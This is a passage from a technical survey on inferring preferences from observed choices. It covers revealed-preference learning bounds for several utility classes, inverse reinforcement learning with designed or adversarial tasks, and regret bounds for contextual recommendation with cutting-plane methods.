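Suppose apples and bread always cost 1 each, and the agent's budget varies between 1 and 2. The agent always spends its whole budget on one of the two goods. Because prices never change, no pattern of purchases violates GARP. For example, if the agent buys apples with a budget of 1.2, bread with 1.3 and apples again with 1.4, some concave, increasing utility function fits those choices. Even after a thousand purchases, the observer can't tell what the agent will buy with a budget it hasn't had before.

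The fat-shattering dimension measures how much freedom of this kind a class of agents has. The class shatters a set of budgets with margin γ if we can fix a threshold for each budget so that, however we then label the budgets "high" or "low", some agent in the class buys at least γ more apples than the threshold at every high budget and at least γ fewer at every low one. The dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters with that margin. In the example, let the margin and every threshold be 0.5. An agent gets at least one apple if it spends its budget on apples and none if it spends it on bread. The class therefore shatters any number of budgets, and its dimension is infinite.

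No number of random purchases is then enough to guarantee an error below a quarter. For any n, suppose the budget is equally likely to be any of 2n amounts, and a coin toss for each amount has decided which good the agent buys with it. After n purchases, at least n of the amounts haven't come up, and the observer can only guess what the agent would buy with those. On average it will get at least a quarter of future purchases wrong.

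Beigman and Vohra proved that the class of all demand functions has infinite dimension, but they also found classes that an observer can learn. *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference* (Zadimoghaddam and Roth, 2012) describes one of these classes by a bounded-jump condition. The agent in the example, which switches from one extreme to the other when its budget barely changes, shows why a limit of this kind helps. Zadimoghaddam and Roth made stronger assumptions about the utility function, which let them obtain fast algorithms and state explicitly how many purchases the observer needs to see.

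### From d² purchases to d

They began with linear utility, which gives each good a fixed weight per unit. One divisible unit of each of d goods is for sale, and the agent buys them in order of weight divided by price, highest first. Suppose it buys apples before bread when apples cost 1.5 times as much, and bread before apples when apples cost twice as much. The weight on apples is then between 1.5 and 2 times the weight on bread, and the observer can predict which of the two the agent will buy first at any price ratio outside that range.

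The algorithm keeps such a range for every pair of goods and predicts with any weights that satisfy all of them. To see how many purchases this takes, consider the price ratios just below the true ratio of two weights. Mark off a stretch of them wide enough that a purchase lands there, and reveals the order of the two goods, with probability δ/d². Once that has happened, the part of the range still in doubt on that side matters with probability at most δ/d². The chance that m purchases all miss the stretch is (1 − δ/d²)^m, which falls below δ/d² when m reaches

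(d²/δ) ln(d²/δ).

Over all pairs combined, the observer predicts all but a fraction δ of purchases with probability 1 − δ. For ten goods and δ = 0.05, this takes about 15,000 purchases.

The same idea works when each good has its own utility curve with diminishing returns, provided that the curves don't bend too sharply. The observer divides each good into k equal portions and treats the marginal utility at each division as a separate weight. This raises the number of unknowns from d to d(k + 2), and the predicted basket is only approximately the best. With ten goods and 20 portions, the formula gives about 13 million purchases.

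For linear utilities, Balcan and colleagues reached the bound of order d/ε mentioned in the first section. They treated prediction as multiclass learning, in which an algorithm learns to give each input one of many labels. The input is a list of prices and a budget, and the label is the basket the agent buys. A linear agent always has a best basket with at most one partly bought good, and this basket costs exactly the budget unless the agent can afford everything. The agent picks the basket of this kind with the highest w·x, so d weights determine every label.

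Each purchase x therefore shows that w·(x − y) is positive for every other basket y on the list. The algorithm looks for the shortest vector w that makes all these differences at least 1, a method known as a support vector machine. The list can be exponentially long, but the algorithm only has to compare x with the second-best basket under w, because if x is worth at least 1 more than that basket, it is worth at least 1 more than all the others. The second-best basket differs from the best only by a transfer of money from one good to another, so the algorithm can find it in about d steps.

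The learned weights depend on at most d of the m purchases in the record, and the observer would get the same weights from those d alone. If those weights gave wrong predictions more than a fraction ε of the time, they would fit the other m − d purchases with probability at most (1 − ε)^(m−d). Allowing for every way to pick d purchases out of m, the observer needs on the order of

(d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε

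purchases for an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ. For ten goods, an error of 5% and 95% confidence, that is about 660, before an unknown constant.

No method can improve the dependence on d. Suppose the agent has a budget of 1. Good 1 and one other good cost 1 each, and the rest cost 10 each. The purchase may show only which of those two goods has the larger weight. There are d − 1 price lists of this kind, and what the agent buys under one needn't reveal anything about the others. If these price lists come up rarely, the observer needs on the order of (d − 1)/ε purchases to see enough of them.

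If no linear utility fits every purchase, perhaps because the agent sometimes errs, the observer can still learn to predict purchases with accuracy within ε of the best linear utility's. The bound on the number of purchases needed then grows roughly as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

### Exact recovery when the observer sets the prices

An observer who sets the prices and the budget can recover some utility functions exactly. Balcan and colleagues assume that each parameter is a fraction whose numerator and denominator each have at most n bits. The table gives orders of magnitude, omitting logarithmic factors, except for the last two entries in the right-hand column, which are exact.

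| Utility function | Agent it describes | Purchases at random prices | Purchases at chosen prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Values every unit of a good equally | d/ε | nd |
| Piecewise linear, up to κ pieces per good | Values later units less | κd/ε, if the observer knows the lengths of the pieces | nκd |
| CES | Substitutes between goods at a constant rate of response to prices | d/ε, if the observer knows ρ | 2 |
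| Leontief | Wants goods in fixed proportions | Constant | 1 |

For a linear agent, the observer compares each other good with good 1. It makes all the goods outside the pair extremely expensive, sets a budget too small for a whole unit of either good in the pair, and varies the price of the one being compared with good 1. The agent buys whichever gives more weight per unit of price, so the observer can find the ratio of the two weights by binary search. After about 4n purchases, the range is narrow enough to round to the exact ratio. With ten goods and ten-digit weights, the nine comparisons take about 360 purchases in total.

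With piecewise linear utility, the observer also needs to know where each piece ends. It sets prices at which the agent would buy the current piece first, then good 1, then the next piece. A binary search finds the budget at which the agent starts buying good 1, and the money spent by then gives the length of the piece.

A CES agent (the letters stand for constant elasticity of substitution) has the utility

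u(x) = (a₁x₁^ρ + … + a_d x_d^ρ)^(1/ρ).

If the budget is too small to buy all of any good, the agent's purchases satisfy

a_j/a₁ = (p_j/p₁)(x_j/x₁)^(1−ρ).

Suppose the agent buys four times as much bread as apples when they cost the same, and equal amounts when bread costs twice as much as apples. The ratio of the weights is the same both times, so 4^(1−ρ) = 2 and ρ is ½. The weight on bread is then √4 = 2 times the weight on apples. More goods don't require more purchases, because each basket contains some of every good. For a Leontief agent, one purchase is enough, because the proportions in the basket are the weights.

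These tiny numbers depend on exact measurement, as with the continuous menus in the first section, so a shopper who buys only whole loaves reveals much less.

### A seller who must make a profit

A shop that experiments with prices may lose money while it learns. Amin, Cummings and colleagues (2015), in *Online Learning and Profit Maximization from Revealed Preferences*, study a seller with one returning customer. The customer's utility is linear, with weights that are multiples of a known step, and no price can exceed 1. The customer spends the same budget every round, so the seller's revenue is fixed and its profit depends on the production cost of the goods it sells. The seller therefore wants prices that lead the customer to buy goods that are cheap to make.

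A seller who knew the weights would need to consider only d price lists, one for each good k. In the list for good k, every good i with a weight below w_k is priced at w_i/w_k, and the rest are priced at 1. All the discounted goods then offer the same utility per unit of money, so the seller can use tiny price cuts to control which of them the customer buys.

To learn the weights, the seller first charges 1 for everything, then lowers the price of one unsold good at a time until the customer buys it. The price at that point shows the good's weight relative to the least attractive good in the original basket. If the customer likes some goods so much that it buys them at any permitted prices, the seller can't learn their weights, but it doesn't need them to set the best prices.

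Learning takes on the order of d rounds. Producing one unit of every good costs at most d, so each of these rounds loses at most d in profit. The total loss is on the order of d², however long the customer keeps returning. This is regret in the seller's profit, not the customer's utility, and the bound assumes that the customer doesn't change its purchases to mislead the seller.

If someone else sets the prices, the seller can still try to predict what the customer will buy. It could list every possible weight vector and predict the basket that the largest number of them would choose. Barring ties, each mistake eliminates at least half of the list. With ten goods and 100 possible weights for each, the seller would make at most 66 mistakes, even if an adversary set the prices, but the list would start with 10²⁰ entries. Amin, Cummings and colleagues instead predict using one weight vector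 drawn at random from the knowledge set. Their method runs in polynomial time and, with high probability, makes on the order of d² mistakes.

### An agent who wants at most k goods

In *Learning the Valuations of a k-demand Agent*, Zhang and Conitzer (2020) study an agent that buys at most k of d indivisible goods and has no fixed budget. It picks the goods with the largest surplus (their value to the agent minus their price) and skips any with a negative surplus. Because the agent can always keep its money, its purchases can reveal how much money each good is worth to it, not only the ratios between those values.

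If k is at least d, the agent decides on each good separately, and the observer can run all the binary searches at once. With k = 1, the observer sees only the agent's favourite at the current prices. Suppose there are 100 goods and the observer prices each at the middle of its range of possible values. The agent buys one good, which halves that good's range. The observer learns little about the other 99, because each may have had only a slightly smaller surplus.

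Zhang and Conitzer's biased binary search avoids this problem by setting prices near the top of each range.

1. Find the value of one reference good by ordinary binary search, with the other goods priced out of reach. Then offer it at slightly below its value.
2. Price each of the other goods so that it beats the reference good only if its value lies in the top slice of its range. With k = 1 and d′ goods still unknown, the slice is a fraction ln(d′)/d′ of the range.
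3. If the agent buys the reference good, cut the top slice off every other range. If it buys another good, keep only the top slice of that good's range.
4. Repeat, dropping each good once its range contains a single value.

With 100 unknown goods, the slice is 4.6% of the range, and the observer makes good progress whichever good the agent buys. If the agent buys the reference good, all 100 ranges shrink slightly, and the observer gains about 6.8 bits of information. If it buys another good, one range shrinks to about a twentieth of its width, and the observer gains about 4.4 bits.

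When values are whole numbers from 0 to W and k is small compared with d, the search takes about

d log W / (k log(d/k)) + d/k

purchases. With 1,000 goods and W around 1,000, that is about 2,000 purchases for k = 1 and 250 for k = 10. Searching for each value separately would take about 10,000.

The first term is necessary because the values contain d log W bits in total, and a choice of k goods out of d carries only about k log(d/k) bits. To see why the second is necessary, suppose every good is worth 1 except one that is worth 0. The learner can check only k goods per purchase, so finding the worthless one takes about d/k purchases.

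When prices are random, the observer can make predictions using any values that fit the record, and a standard shortest-path algorithm finds such values. The observer needs at least on the order of d/ε purchases and at most about k log d times that many. In simulations with up to 100 goods, fewer than 10% of predictions were wrong after 500 purchases, and the error depended only mildly on d and k. Zhang and Conitzer kept all prices at or below zero in these simulations so that the agent always took exactly k goods. They therefore didn't test predictions for cases where the agent would rather keep its money.

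### Patience

Goods can also differ in when they arrive. Chase and Prasad (2018), in *Learning Time Dependent Choice*, study an agent that chooses between plans, each with a payoff in every one of T periods. The agent multiplies the payoff in period t by a discount factor D(t) and picks the plan with the larger sum, so its utility is linear with T weights. If the observer knows only that D falls over time, the VC dimension is between T − 1 and T + 1, so the number of random choices the observer needs grows in proportion to T.

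Economists usually assume a formula for D. Exponential discounting uses δ^t. Hyperbolic discounting uses 1/(1 + αt), so a one-day delay matters more today than a year from now. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting leaves the first period at full value and multiplies later ones by βδ^(t−1). Chase and Prasad prove that the VC dimension grows only as log T for all three.

For exponential discounting, the proof bounds N, the number of pairs of plans that can be shattered, by counting the roots of polynomials. After division by δ, the difference in value between two plans is a polynomial in δ of degree at most T − 1, and its sign determines the agent's choice. Each polynomial has at most T − 1 roots, so N pairs of plans have at most N(T − 1). These roots divide the possible values of δ into at most N(T − 1) + 1 intervals, and all agents within an interval make the same N choices. Shattering the N pairs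 requires all 2^N combinations of choices, so 2^N can be at most N(T − 1) + 1. With a payoff for each day of a year, N is at most 12, compared with at least 364 when D can be any decreasing function. For a 5% error and 95% confidence, the standard sample formula gives about 300 random choices instead of about 7,300, again ignoring a constant factor.

An observer who chooses which plans to offer can ignore T. The observer offers m now or 1 in the next period, and an exponential agent waits exactly when δ exceeds m. If m is chosen so that each answer halves the range of possible values, ten answers give δ to within 1/1024. This assumes that the payoffs are already in units of utility. If the observer offers money and each extra dollar adds less to the agent's utility, the search will give the wrong δ.

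### A neural network for utility

The numbers above rely on a known form for the utility function. *Uncovering Utility Functions from Observed Outcomes* (Grześkiewicz, 2025) proposes an algorithm, Preference Extraction and Reward Learning (PEARL), that can also fit a flexible neural network.

1. Test the record for GARP. If it fails, use Afriat's efficiency index to scale the baskets down until it passes.
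2. Start with a guess at the utility function. For each purchase, find the cheapest basket that would have been at least as good under that guess.
3. Add up the differences between the cost of these baskets and what the agent actually spent. Adjust the guess to reduce the total, and return to step 2.

If the guess is right, the total in step 3 is the money the agent wasted. Grześkiewicz constrains the network so that utility rises with the amount of each good, with diminishing returns.

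The tests used simulated purchases, some of them by an agent with a Cobb–Douglas utility, which raises each quantity to a power and multiplies the results, with the powers summing to 1. Without noise, PEARL recovered the true powers when it had the correct formula. The neural network, which didn't have the formula, predicted purchases and their response to prices with almost no error. Grześkiewicz then added two kinds of noise. One was random variation in the quantities, and the other came from shocks that affect demand and prices together, as when hot weather raises both the demand for ice cream and its price. PEARL predicted purchases better than standard machine-learning methods both with and without noise.

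Recovering the powers from noiseless purchases is an easy test, because a Cobb–Douglas agent spends a share of its budget on each good equal to that good's power, so one exact purchase is enough to find them all. The network's predictions are stronger evidence, but there is no guarantee on how many purchases it needs. Beigman and Vohra's result implies that no such guarantee could cover every concave utility.

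## Learning rewards from repeated demonstrations, from 2017

The plans in the last section fixed every payoff in advance. In most behaviour, each action also changes what the agent can do next. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's preferences from such behaviour. In this section, the agent always acts optimally for its own rewards, except where errors are discussed. The observer also knows how each action affects the world, except in a later part.

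### A policy as a single option

The standard model is a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in one of a finite number of states. The agent picks an action, which sets the probabilities of the next state, and collects the reward attached to the state it reaches. A policy gives an action for every state. The agent discounts later rewards by a factor of γ per step.

Suppose a courier has to reach a gate and wait there, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. Crossing a flower bed takes one step, and following the path takes three. The table shows each policy's occupancy, which is the share of discounted time the courier spends in each place.

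| Policy | Flower bed | Path | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the bed | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Follow the path | 0 | 0.271 | 0.729 |

A policy's value is the sum of each state's reward times its occupancy, so it is a linear utility with occupancies as the attributes and rewards as the weights. If the rewards are g for the gate, 0 for the path and θ for the flower bed, crossing the bed is worth 0.1θ + 0.9g and taking the path is worth 0.729g. The courier crosses exactly when θ is above −1.71g.

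A demonstration is thus a choice from a menu of policies. With ten states and four actions in each, the menu has about a million policies, but the observer has only ten weights to find.

### One task, many explanations

If g is 0.2, a courier who crosses the bed reveals only that θ is above −0.342, and watching the same trip again adds nothing. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called this problem degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same policy optimal. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, the set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, under which all policies are equally good. Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward function that best separates the observed policy from the alternatives, which gives the observer a single answer but no reason to think it is the agent's actual reward function.

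Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work with the whole set of reward functions that fit, called the feasible reward set. Their tasks last H steps, and a reward may depend on the step h, the state s and the action a. A reward function fits the agent's policy exactly when it has the form

r_h(s, a) = V_h(s) − (the average of V_{h+1} over the next state) − (a penalty, if the agent never takes a in s at step h).

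The V's can be any numbers, as long as the final V is zero and the rewards stay within their size limits. The penalties can be any numbers that aren't negative. The V's cancel over a whole task. For example, subtracting 1 from the agent's reward when it enters a room and adding 1 back when it leaves, or at the end of the task, doesn't change which policy is best.

With S states, A actions and an agent that takes one action in each state, there are HS values of V and HS(A − 1) penalties, or HSA free numbers in total. This equals the number of unknown rewards, so even a complete demonstration only rules out negative penalties and gives no equation that the rewards must satisfy.

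None of this matters while the task stays the same. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gave a method that performs nearly as well as the agent without necessarily recovering its rewards. A policy with the same occupancies as the agent's has the same value, whatever the weights are. But when the task changes, the observer may need to know the rewards. If g drops to 0.1, the courier crosses only when θ is above −0.171, and the observer can't tell from the earlier trip whether it is.

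### Tasks that the observer designs

Amin and colleagues therefore let the observer see the same agent in a series of tasks. The agent's reward in each task is θ + R, where θ is unknown and stays the same across tasks, and R is known and specific to the task. For a driver, R might reward parking in a given space, while θ might reward courtesy to pedestrians and other drivers.

Two reward functions are behaviourally equivalent if they lead to the same optimal policies in every task, which happens exactly when they differ by a constant. Every policy's occupancies sum to 1, so a constant adds the same amount to every policy's value. To separate θ from any θ′ that differs from it by more than a constant, the observer sets R = −θ′. An agent with rewards θ′ is then indifferent between all policies. But an agent with rewards θ must value some state j above some state i, so if it starts in i and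 can either stay there or move permanently to j, it strictly prefers to move.

In the design from the first section, the agent either stays in its state or leaves for a reference state worth zero, and the observer varies R. The next table covers three states with true rewards of 0.3, −0.6 and 0.8. At the start, the observer knows that each reward lies between −1 and 1. Each cell gives the R that the observer adds, what the agent does, and the remaining range for the true reward.

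| Task | True reward 0.3 | True reward −0.6 | True reward 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0: stays, 0 to 1 | 0: leaves, −1 to 0 | 0: stays, 0 to 1 |
| 2 | −0.5: leaves, 0 to 0.5 | 0.5: leaves, −1 to −0.5 | −0.5: stays, 0.5 to 1 |
| 3 | −0.25: stays, 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.75: stays, −0.75 to −0.5 | −0.75: stays, 0.75 to 1 |

After five tasks, the midpoint of every range is within 1/32 of the true reward. Reaching this accuracy for a thousand states would also take only five tasks, consistent with the first section's bound of order log(1/ε).

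The saving depends on seeing the whole policy. If the observer sees only one walk per task, from a random starting state, it learns only what the agent does in that state. Seeing each of the S states at least once then takes on the order of S log S walks.

In practice, observers can seldom build any environment they like. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already considered an observer with a fixed collection of environments. Trying them all would reveal as much as the collection can, so the question is which few to try. The first bound on the number of demonstrations for a version of this problem came in 2026.

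### Tasks set by an adversary

When an adversary sets the tasks, Amin and colleagues have the observer propose a policy for each one. If the policy's value is within ε of the best, the agent accepts it. Otherwise the observer has made a mistake, and the agent demonstrates its own policy. The observer keeps an ellipsoid that contains every weight vector still possible.

1. Take the centre c of the ellipsoid as the estimate of θ, and propose the best policy for the rewards c + R.
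2. If the agent accepts, leave the ellipsoid alone.
3. If the agent demonstrates a better policy, cut the ellipsoid through c and discard the half that the demonstration rules out.
4. Draw the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining half, and use its centre in the next task.

Let x be the occupancies of the observer's policy and x* those of the agent's. Because this was a mistake, (θ + R)·(x* − x) is above ε. Because the observer proposed the best policy for its estimate, (c + R)·(x* − x) is at most zero. Subtracting one from the other gives

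(θ − c)·(x* − x) > ε.

R has dropped out, and the true weights lie strictly on one side of a plane through c.

With two weights, suppose the ellipsoid is a disc of radius 1. The smallest ellipse around half of it has its centre a third of the way from the cut to the edge. It reaches 0.67 from that centre across the cut and 1.15 along it. The ellipse is longer than the disc and takes back some weights that the cut had removed, but its area is only 77% of the disc's. A standard lemma from linear programming covers any number of weights d: each step multiplies the volume by at most

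e^(−1/(2(d+1))).

For d = 6 this is 0.93, so a mistake removes at least 7% of the volume. A cut through the centre of gravity would remove at least 37%, but the observer would have to find that centre in an increasingly complicated solid. A centre and a matrix are enough to specify an ellipsoid, and short formulas update both.

The volume can't shrink forever. Any weight vector v that a cut removes has (v − c)·(x* − x) below zero, so (θ − v)·(x* − x) is above ε. The entries of x* − x sum to at most 2 in absolute value, so v must differ from θ by more than ε/2 on at least one weight. The ellipsoid therefore keeps every permitted vector closer than that, and these always include a ball of radius ε/4. It starts as a ball of radius √d, just large enough to hold all weights between −1 and 1. The volume can thus fall by a factor of at most (4√d/ε)^d, and the number of mistakes is at most

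2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε),

which is O(d² log(d/ε)).

For d = 6 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 443 mistakes, however many tasks follow. Halving ε adds 58. Using the exact factor for six weights, 0.92, instead of the lemma's rounded one lowers the bound to 378. The same argument with cuts through the centre of gravity gives 57. If rewards depend on d features of a state, such as noise or distance from a pedestrian, the bound depends on d and not on the number of states.

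Amin and colleagues also prove that any method can be made to err on the order of d log(1/ε) times. As in the lower bound of Lobel and colleagues, the adversary asks about one weight at a time. It uses R to place the threshold in the middle of the remaining range, so the observer can only guess and errs about half the time. For six weights and ε = 0.05, the proof guarantees only four or five mistakes on average, far below 443. The upper bound grows faster with d than this lower bound, by slightly more than a factor of d.

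The mistake bound doesn't limit when the mistakes happen, so an adversary can save hard tasks for later. It also doesn't guarantee that the observer ever learns θ. If no possible task could cause another mistake, the centre is within ε of θ on every weight, but the observer can't force the adversary to set the tasks needed to reach that point. An observer who can choose R in a fixed environment can identify θ in O(d² log(d/ε)) tasks, with an error that depends on how much the available policies' occupancies vary. If the occupancies don't vary in some direction, the agent's behaviour reveals nothing about the weights in that direction.

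### Demonstrations that are single walks

People usually demonstrate a task by doing it once rather than saying what they would do in every state. A single walk involves luck, so its total reward may be weak evidence about the policy behind it. Amin and colleagues therefore have the agent judge each action and object to any that would lose more than ε even if followed by the best possible behaviour.

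The agent then demonstrates from the state where the observer went wrong. If it started again from the beginning, it might never reach that state, and the demonstration would be irrelevant to the mistake.

A cut based on a single noisy walk could permanently remove the true weights, so the observer collects a batch of mistakes, averages the demonstrated occupancies and its own, and makes one cut per batch. The batch size must grow in proportion to 1/ε² for the average to be reliable. The total number of mistakes is then of order d²/ε², up to logarithmic factors, so halving ε roughly quadruples the bound instead of adding 58 to it, as before.

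### Rewards that depend on the context

A doctor may weigh the same side effect differently for a patient of 30 and one of 80. Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*, extend the ellipsoid method to such agents. The context is a list of q fixed attributes, such as age and weight, and the reward weight on each of d features is a linear function of them. The observer has to learn a table of qd numbers, and it does so with the same cuts in qd dimensions. The number of mistakes is

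O(q²d² log(qd/((1 − γ)ε))).

With six features and three context attributes, there are 18 unknown numbers instead of six, which raises the factor 2d(d + 1) in the original bound from 84 to 684. But the observer can act well for patients unlike any it has seen, and the bound doesn't depend on the number of different patients.

With single walks, the bound again grows as 1/ε². For this case, Belogolovsky and colleagues favour a simpler method that adjusts the whole table slightly after each demonstration. It needs one walk per context and never requires the agent to judge a proposal, and the number of demonstrations grows only with the logarithm of qd. The two guarantees aren't directly comparable, because the simpler method's covers all demonstrations and concerns average performance over random contexts, while the ellipsoid bound limits mistakes against an adversary. In tests built from records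 of sepsis patients, one walk per context was enough for their method, while a method that copied the doctors' actions needed more.

Copying is also a problem when many answers are equally good. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies single-step tasks, such as answering a question, in which the agent gives one of perhaps millions of correct answers. A reward function that accepts every answer fits all demonstrations, so ruling out reward functions one by one isn't enough. Fitting a model of how the agent picks its answers can also fail, because an optimal agent may choose among correct answers in any way.

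Joshi and colleagues assume only that the true reward function belongs to a known list of N candidates. Their method answers nearly as well as an optimal agent after on the order of log(N)/ε demonstrations, however many correct answers there are. For a million candidates and a 5% error rate, that is about 280 times an unknown constant. The method works even if the demonstrations depend on earlier ones. If the agent is not optimal, the observer aims only to match it, and the number of demonstrations can grow as 1/ε².

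### When the observer must also learn the dynamics

The bounds so far assume that the observer knows the dynamics, meaning the probabilities with which actions lead to states. If it doesn't, a small error in its estimate of these probabilities can cause a large error in the preferences it infers. Suppose the agent can either press a button that leads to room A with probability 50.5% and to room B otherwise, or toss a fair coin to choose the room. If it presses the button, it must like A at least as much as B. An observer who estimates the button's probability of leading to A at 49.5% would conclude that the agent likes B at least as much as A.

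Metelli and colleagues use a similar example to show that the feasible set can jump when rewards attach only to states, as they do in the work of Amin and colleagues. If rewards can also depend on the action and the step, the set changes smoothly, because a tiny reward for pressing the button explains the behaviour under either estimate. For rewards of this kind, they find how many samples it takes to learn the entire feasible set to within ε. In each sample, the observer picks any state and action, sees where the action leads and sees what the agent would do in that state. With probability 1 − δ of success, the number needed is of order

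(H³SA/ε²)(S + log(1/δ)).

This is a lower bound, and an observer who samples everything equally often matches it up to logarithmic factors. With 20 states, five actions, ten steps, ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, it comes to about 230 million samples, ignoring constant factors. Nearly all of these are for estimating the dynamics, since 200 samples are enough to learn the whole policy of an agent that always takes the same action in a given state and step.

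Often the observer can't choose freely which states to visit. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, gave the first methods that need only polynomially many samples and polynomial running time, both when the data is collected in advance and when the observer explores by acting. They also proved that their sample sizes are nearly the smallest possible, and that the learned rewards carry over to a new task if it is similar enough to the old one. Data collected in advance may leave parts of the world unseen. According to *Reward Compatibility* (2025), work from 2024 handles this by estimating two sets, one inside the feasible set and one that contains it.

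### Faster learning from agents who err

An agent that errs at random can reveal more about its preferences than one that never errs, as in the logit model of single choices. The version of this model for sequences adds β times the entropy (randomness) of the agent's choices to its rewards. The agent then picks each action with logit probabilities, where an action's utility includes whatever is likely to follow from it. A larger β makes the choices noisier.

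*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) analyses a standard estimate for agents of this kind, which picks the weights under which the agent would, on average, collect the same feature totals as in the demonstrations. The paper proves that the squared error in the weights, with more importance given to errors that affect behaviour, shrinks in proportion to 1/n after n walks. It also proves that the mismatch between the agent's behaviour and the behaviour that the learned rewards produce shrinks at the same rate. Earlier guarantees for inverse reinforcement learning shrank only as 1/√n, so cutting the mismatch to a tenth took a hundred times as many walks, rather than ten times as many.

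If actions have deterministic outcomes, the squared error is of order βd/n, up to logarithmic factors, and no method can do better. If outcomes are random, the guaranteed error can be larger. Maximum likelihood might avoid this increase, but it requires solving a non-convex problem, which may have no fast solution. It is not known whether any method is both fast and statistically optimal when outcomes are random.

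These results concern a single environment, where noise doesn't remove all of the ambiguity. Charges and refunds like those described earlier also leave a noisy agent's behaviour unchanged. But they have to fit the dynamics and the discount factor, so they no longer cancel when either changes. *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that behaviour under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine the rewards up to a constant.

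### Choosing where to watch

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026), Villin, Freihaut and colleagues returned to the question of which environments from a fixed collection to try. A robotics lab, for example, can easily change an object's weight or friction but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. The paper assumes that the agent makes errors as in the previous model, with a known noise level.

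The observer first goes through the environments in rotation until its estimate is reliable. It then picks the environment that would add the most information in directions where it has little, much like the D-optimal rule for comparisons. After n walks, the agent's loss from using the learned rewards is of order 1/n in every environment in the collection, up to logarithmic factors. The number of environments affects how long the rotation lasts, but not this rate. In a new environment, some loss may remain no matter how many more demonstrations the observer sees, if behaviour there depends on rewards that the collection never reveals.

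Villin and colleagues tested the method on random worlds with 20 states and five actions. The observer saw 100 walks in ten varied environments, then faced 1,000 new environments.

| How the observer learned | Worst loss in a new environment |
|---|---|
| Most informative environment from the start | 0.126 |
| Rotation, then most informative | 0.136 |
| Rotation throughout | 0.196 |
| Copying actions seen in one environment | 0.200 |
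| Inferring rewards from one environment | 0.244 |

The best result came from skipping the rotation, but the guarantee doesn't cover that result because the proof requires rotation. Inferring rewards from a single environment did worse than copying the agent's actions. Choosing between the ten environments helped much less when they differed from one another by similar amounts, with a loss of 0.029 for choosing and 0.032 for rotation.

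The advantage was larger with 100 random mazes, where the agent valued three goals by different amounts. An observer that chose the most informative maze from the start needed 20 walks to reach the loss that rotation reached after 100. The observer often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. If the rest of such a maze is open, the agent wanders at random, which shows that it values all reachable squares equally.

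## Learning from accepted and corrected recommendations, from 2017

The main example in *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2021) is a navigation app that recommends a route for each trip and then observes which route the driver takes. Each route has attributes such as travel time, traffic, distance and number of turns, but how the driver weighs them is hidden from the app. Drivers decide their own journeys, so the app can't choose trips that would reveal more about these weights.

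Each round has three steps.

1. A menu arrives, possibly from an adversary.
2. The observer recommends an option x̂ from it.
3. The agent takes its best option x, and the observer sees which one that is.

The loss in a round is w·(x − x̂), and the regret is the sum of the losses over T rounds. The observer never sees the size of a loss. Researchers call this problem contextual recommendation or online inverse linear optimisation. Except where noted, the agent has a linear utility and never errs. The weight vector w and all options also have length at most 1, except where noted, so the loss in a round is at most 2.

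### Why ordinary cuts are not enough

Suppose the observer keeps an estimate p of the weights and recommends the best option under p. Let δ = x − x̂ be the correction. The agent likes x at least as much as x̂, so w·δ is at least zero. The estimate ranks x̂ at least as high as x, so p·δ is at most zero. Therefore

w·δ ≤ (w − p)·δ.

So each correction gives a cutting plane through p. Since δ has length at most 2, the loss is at most twice the distance from w to that plane. If the sum of these distances is small, the total loss is also small.

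Cutting-plane methods usually guarantee only that some cut will pass within a given distance of w after a certain number of steps, not that the sum will be small. Gollapudi and colleagues point out that later cuts may be far from w again. For example, if the first menus involve only two of three attributes, the losses shrink as the triangle of possible weights narrows to a sliver, but the next menu that involves the third attribute can still cause a large loss.

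The ellipsoid method of Amin and colleagues limits only the number of losses above a tolerance ε, and it relies on the agent to object when one occurs. Smaller losses can still add up to εT over T rounds. In the present problem, nobody tells the observer which losses are small.

### From √T to d log T

In 2017 Bärmann, Pokutta and Schneider showed that a standard learning method, online gradient descent, keeps the regret to order √T. In its simplest form, the observer starts at p = 0 and adds ηδ to the estimate after each correction, where η is a small step size. The squared distance from p to w then changes by

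−2η(w − p)·δ + η²|δ|².

The squared distance starts at no more than 1 and can't become negative. Adding up the changes shows that the regret is at most 1/(2η) + 2ηT, which is 2√T when η = 1/(2√T). Over a million rounds, the regret is at most 2,000, or an average of 0.002 per round.

No method can improve on √T for general problems of this type, in which the corrections may be arbitrary vectors. But Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025), in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, note that every correction in this problem comes from a choice that is optimal for w, so it carries more information. Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel used this fact in 2021 to reach order d⁴ log T. Their observer keeps a region of possible weights and uses the centre of the smallest ball containing that region as its estimate. Ignoring constants, d⁴ log T with six attributes is smaller than √T only after about 700 million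 rounds.

Gollapudi and colleagues reduced the bound to order d log T. They expand the knowledge set to include every point within 1/T of it, and use the expanded set's centre of gravity as the estimate. By a version of Grünbaum's theorem, each round with a sizeable loss removes a constant fraction of the expanded set's volume. Because this set always contains a ball of radius 1/T, its volume can shrink by at most a factor of about T^d, so there are at most order d log T such rounds. The losses in the other rounds are too small to affect the bound, even added up over T rounds.

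They also found a bound that doesn't grow with T. If the observer uses the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the knowledge set, the regret is at most exp(O(d log d)). The term exp(d log d) equals d^d, which is already 46,656 for six attributes.

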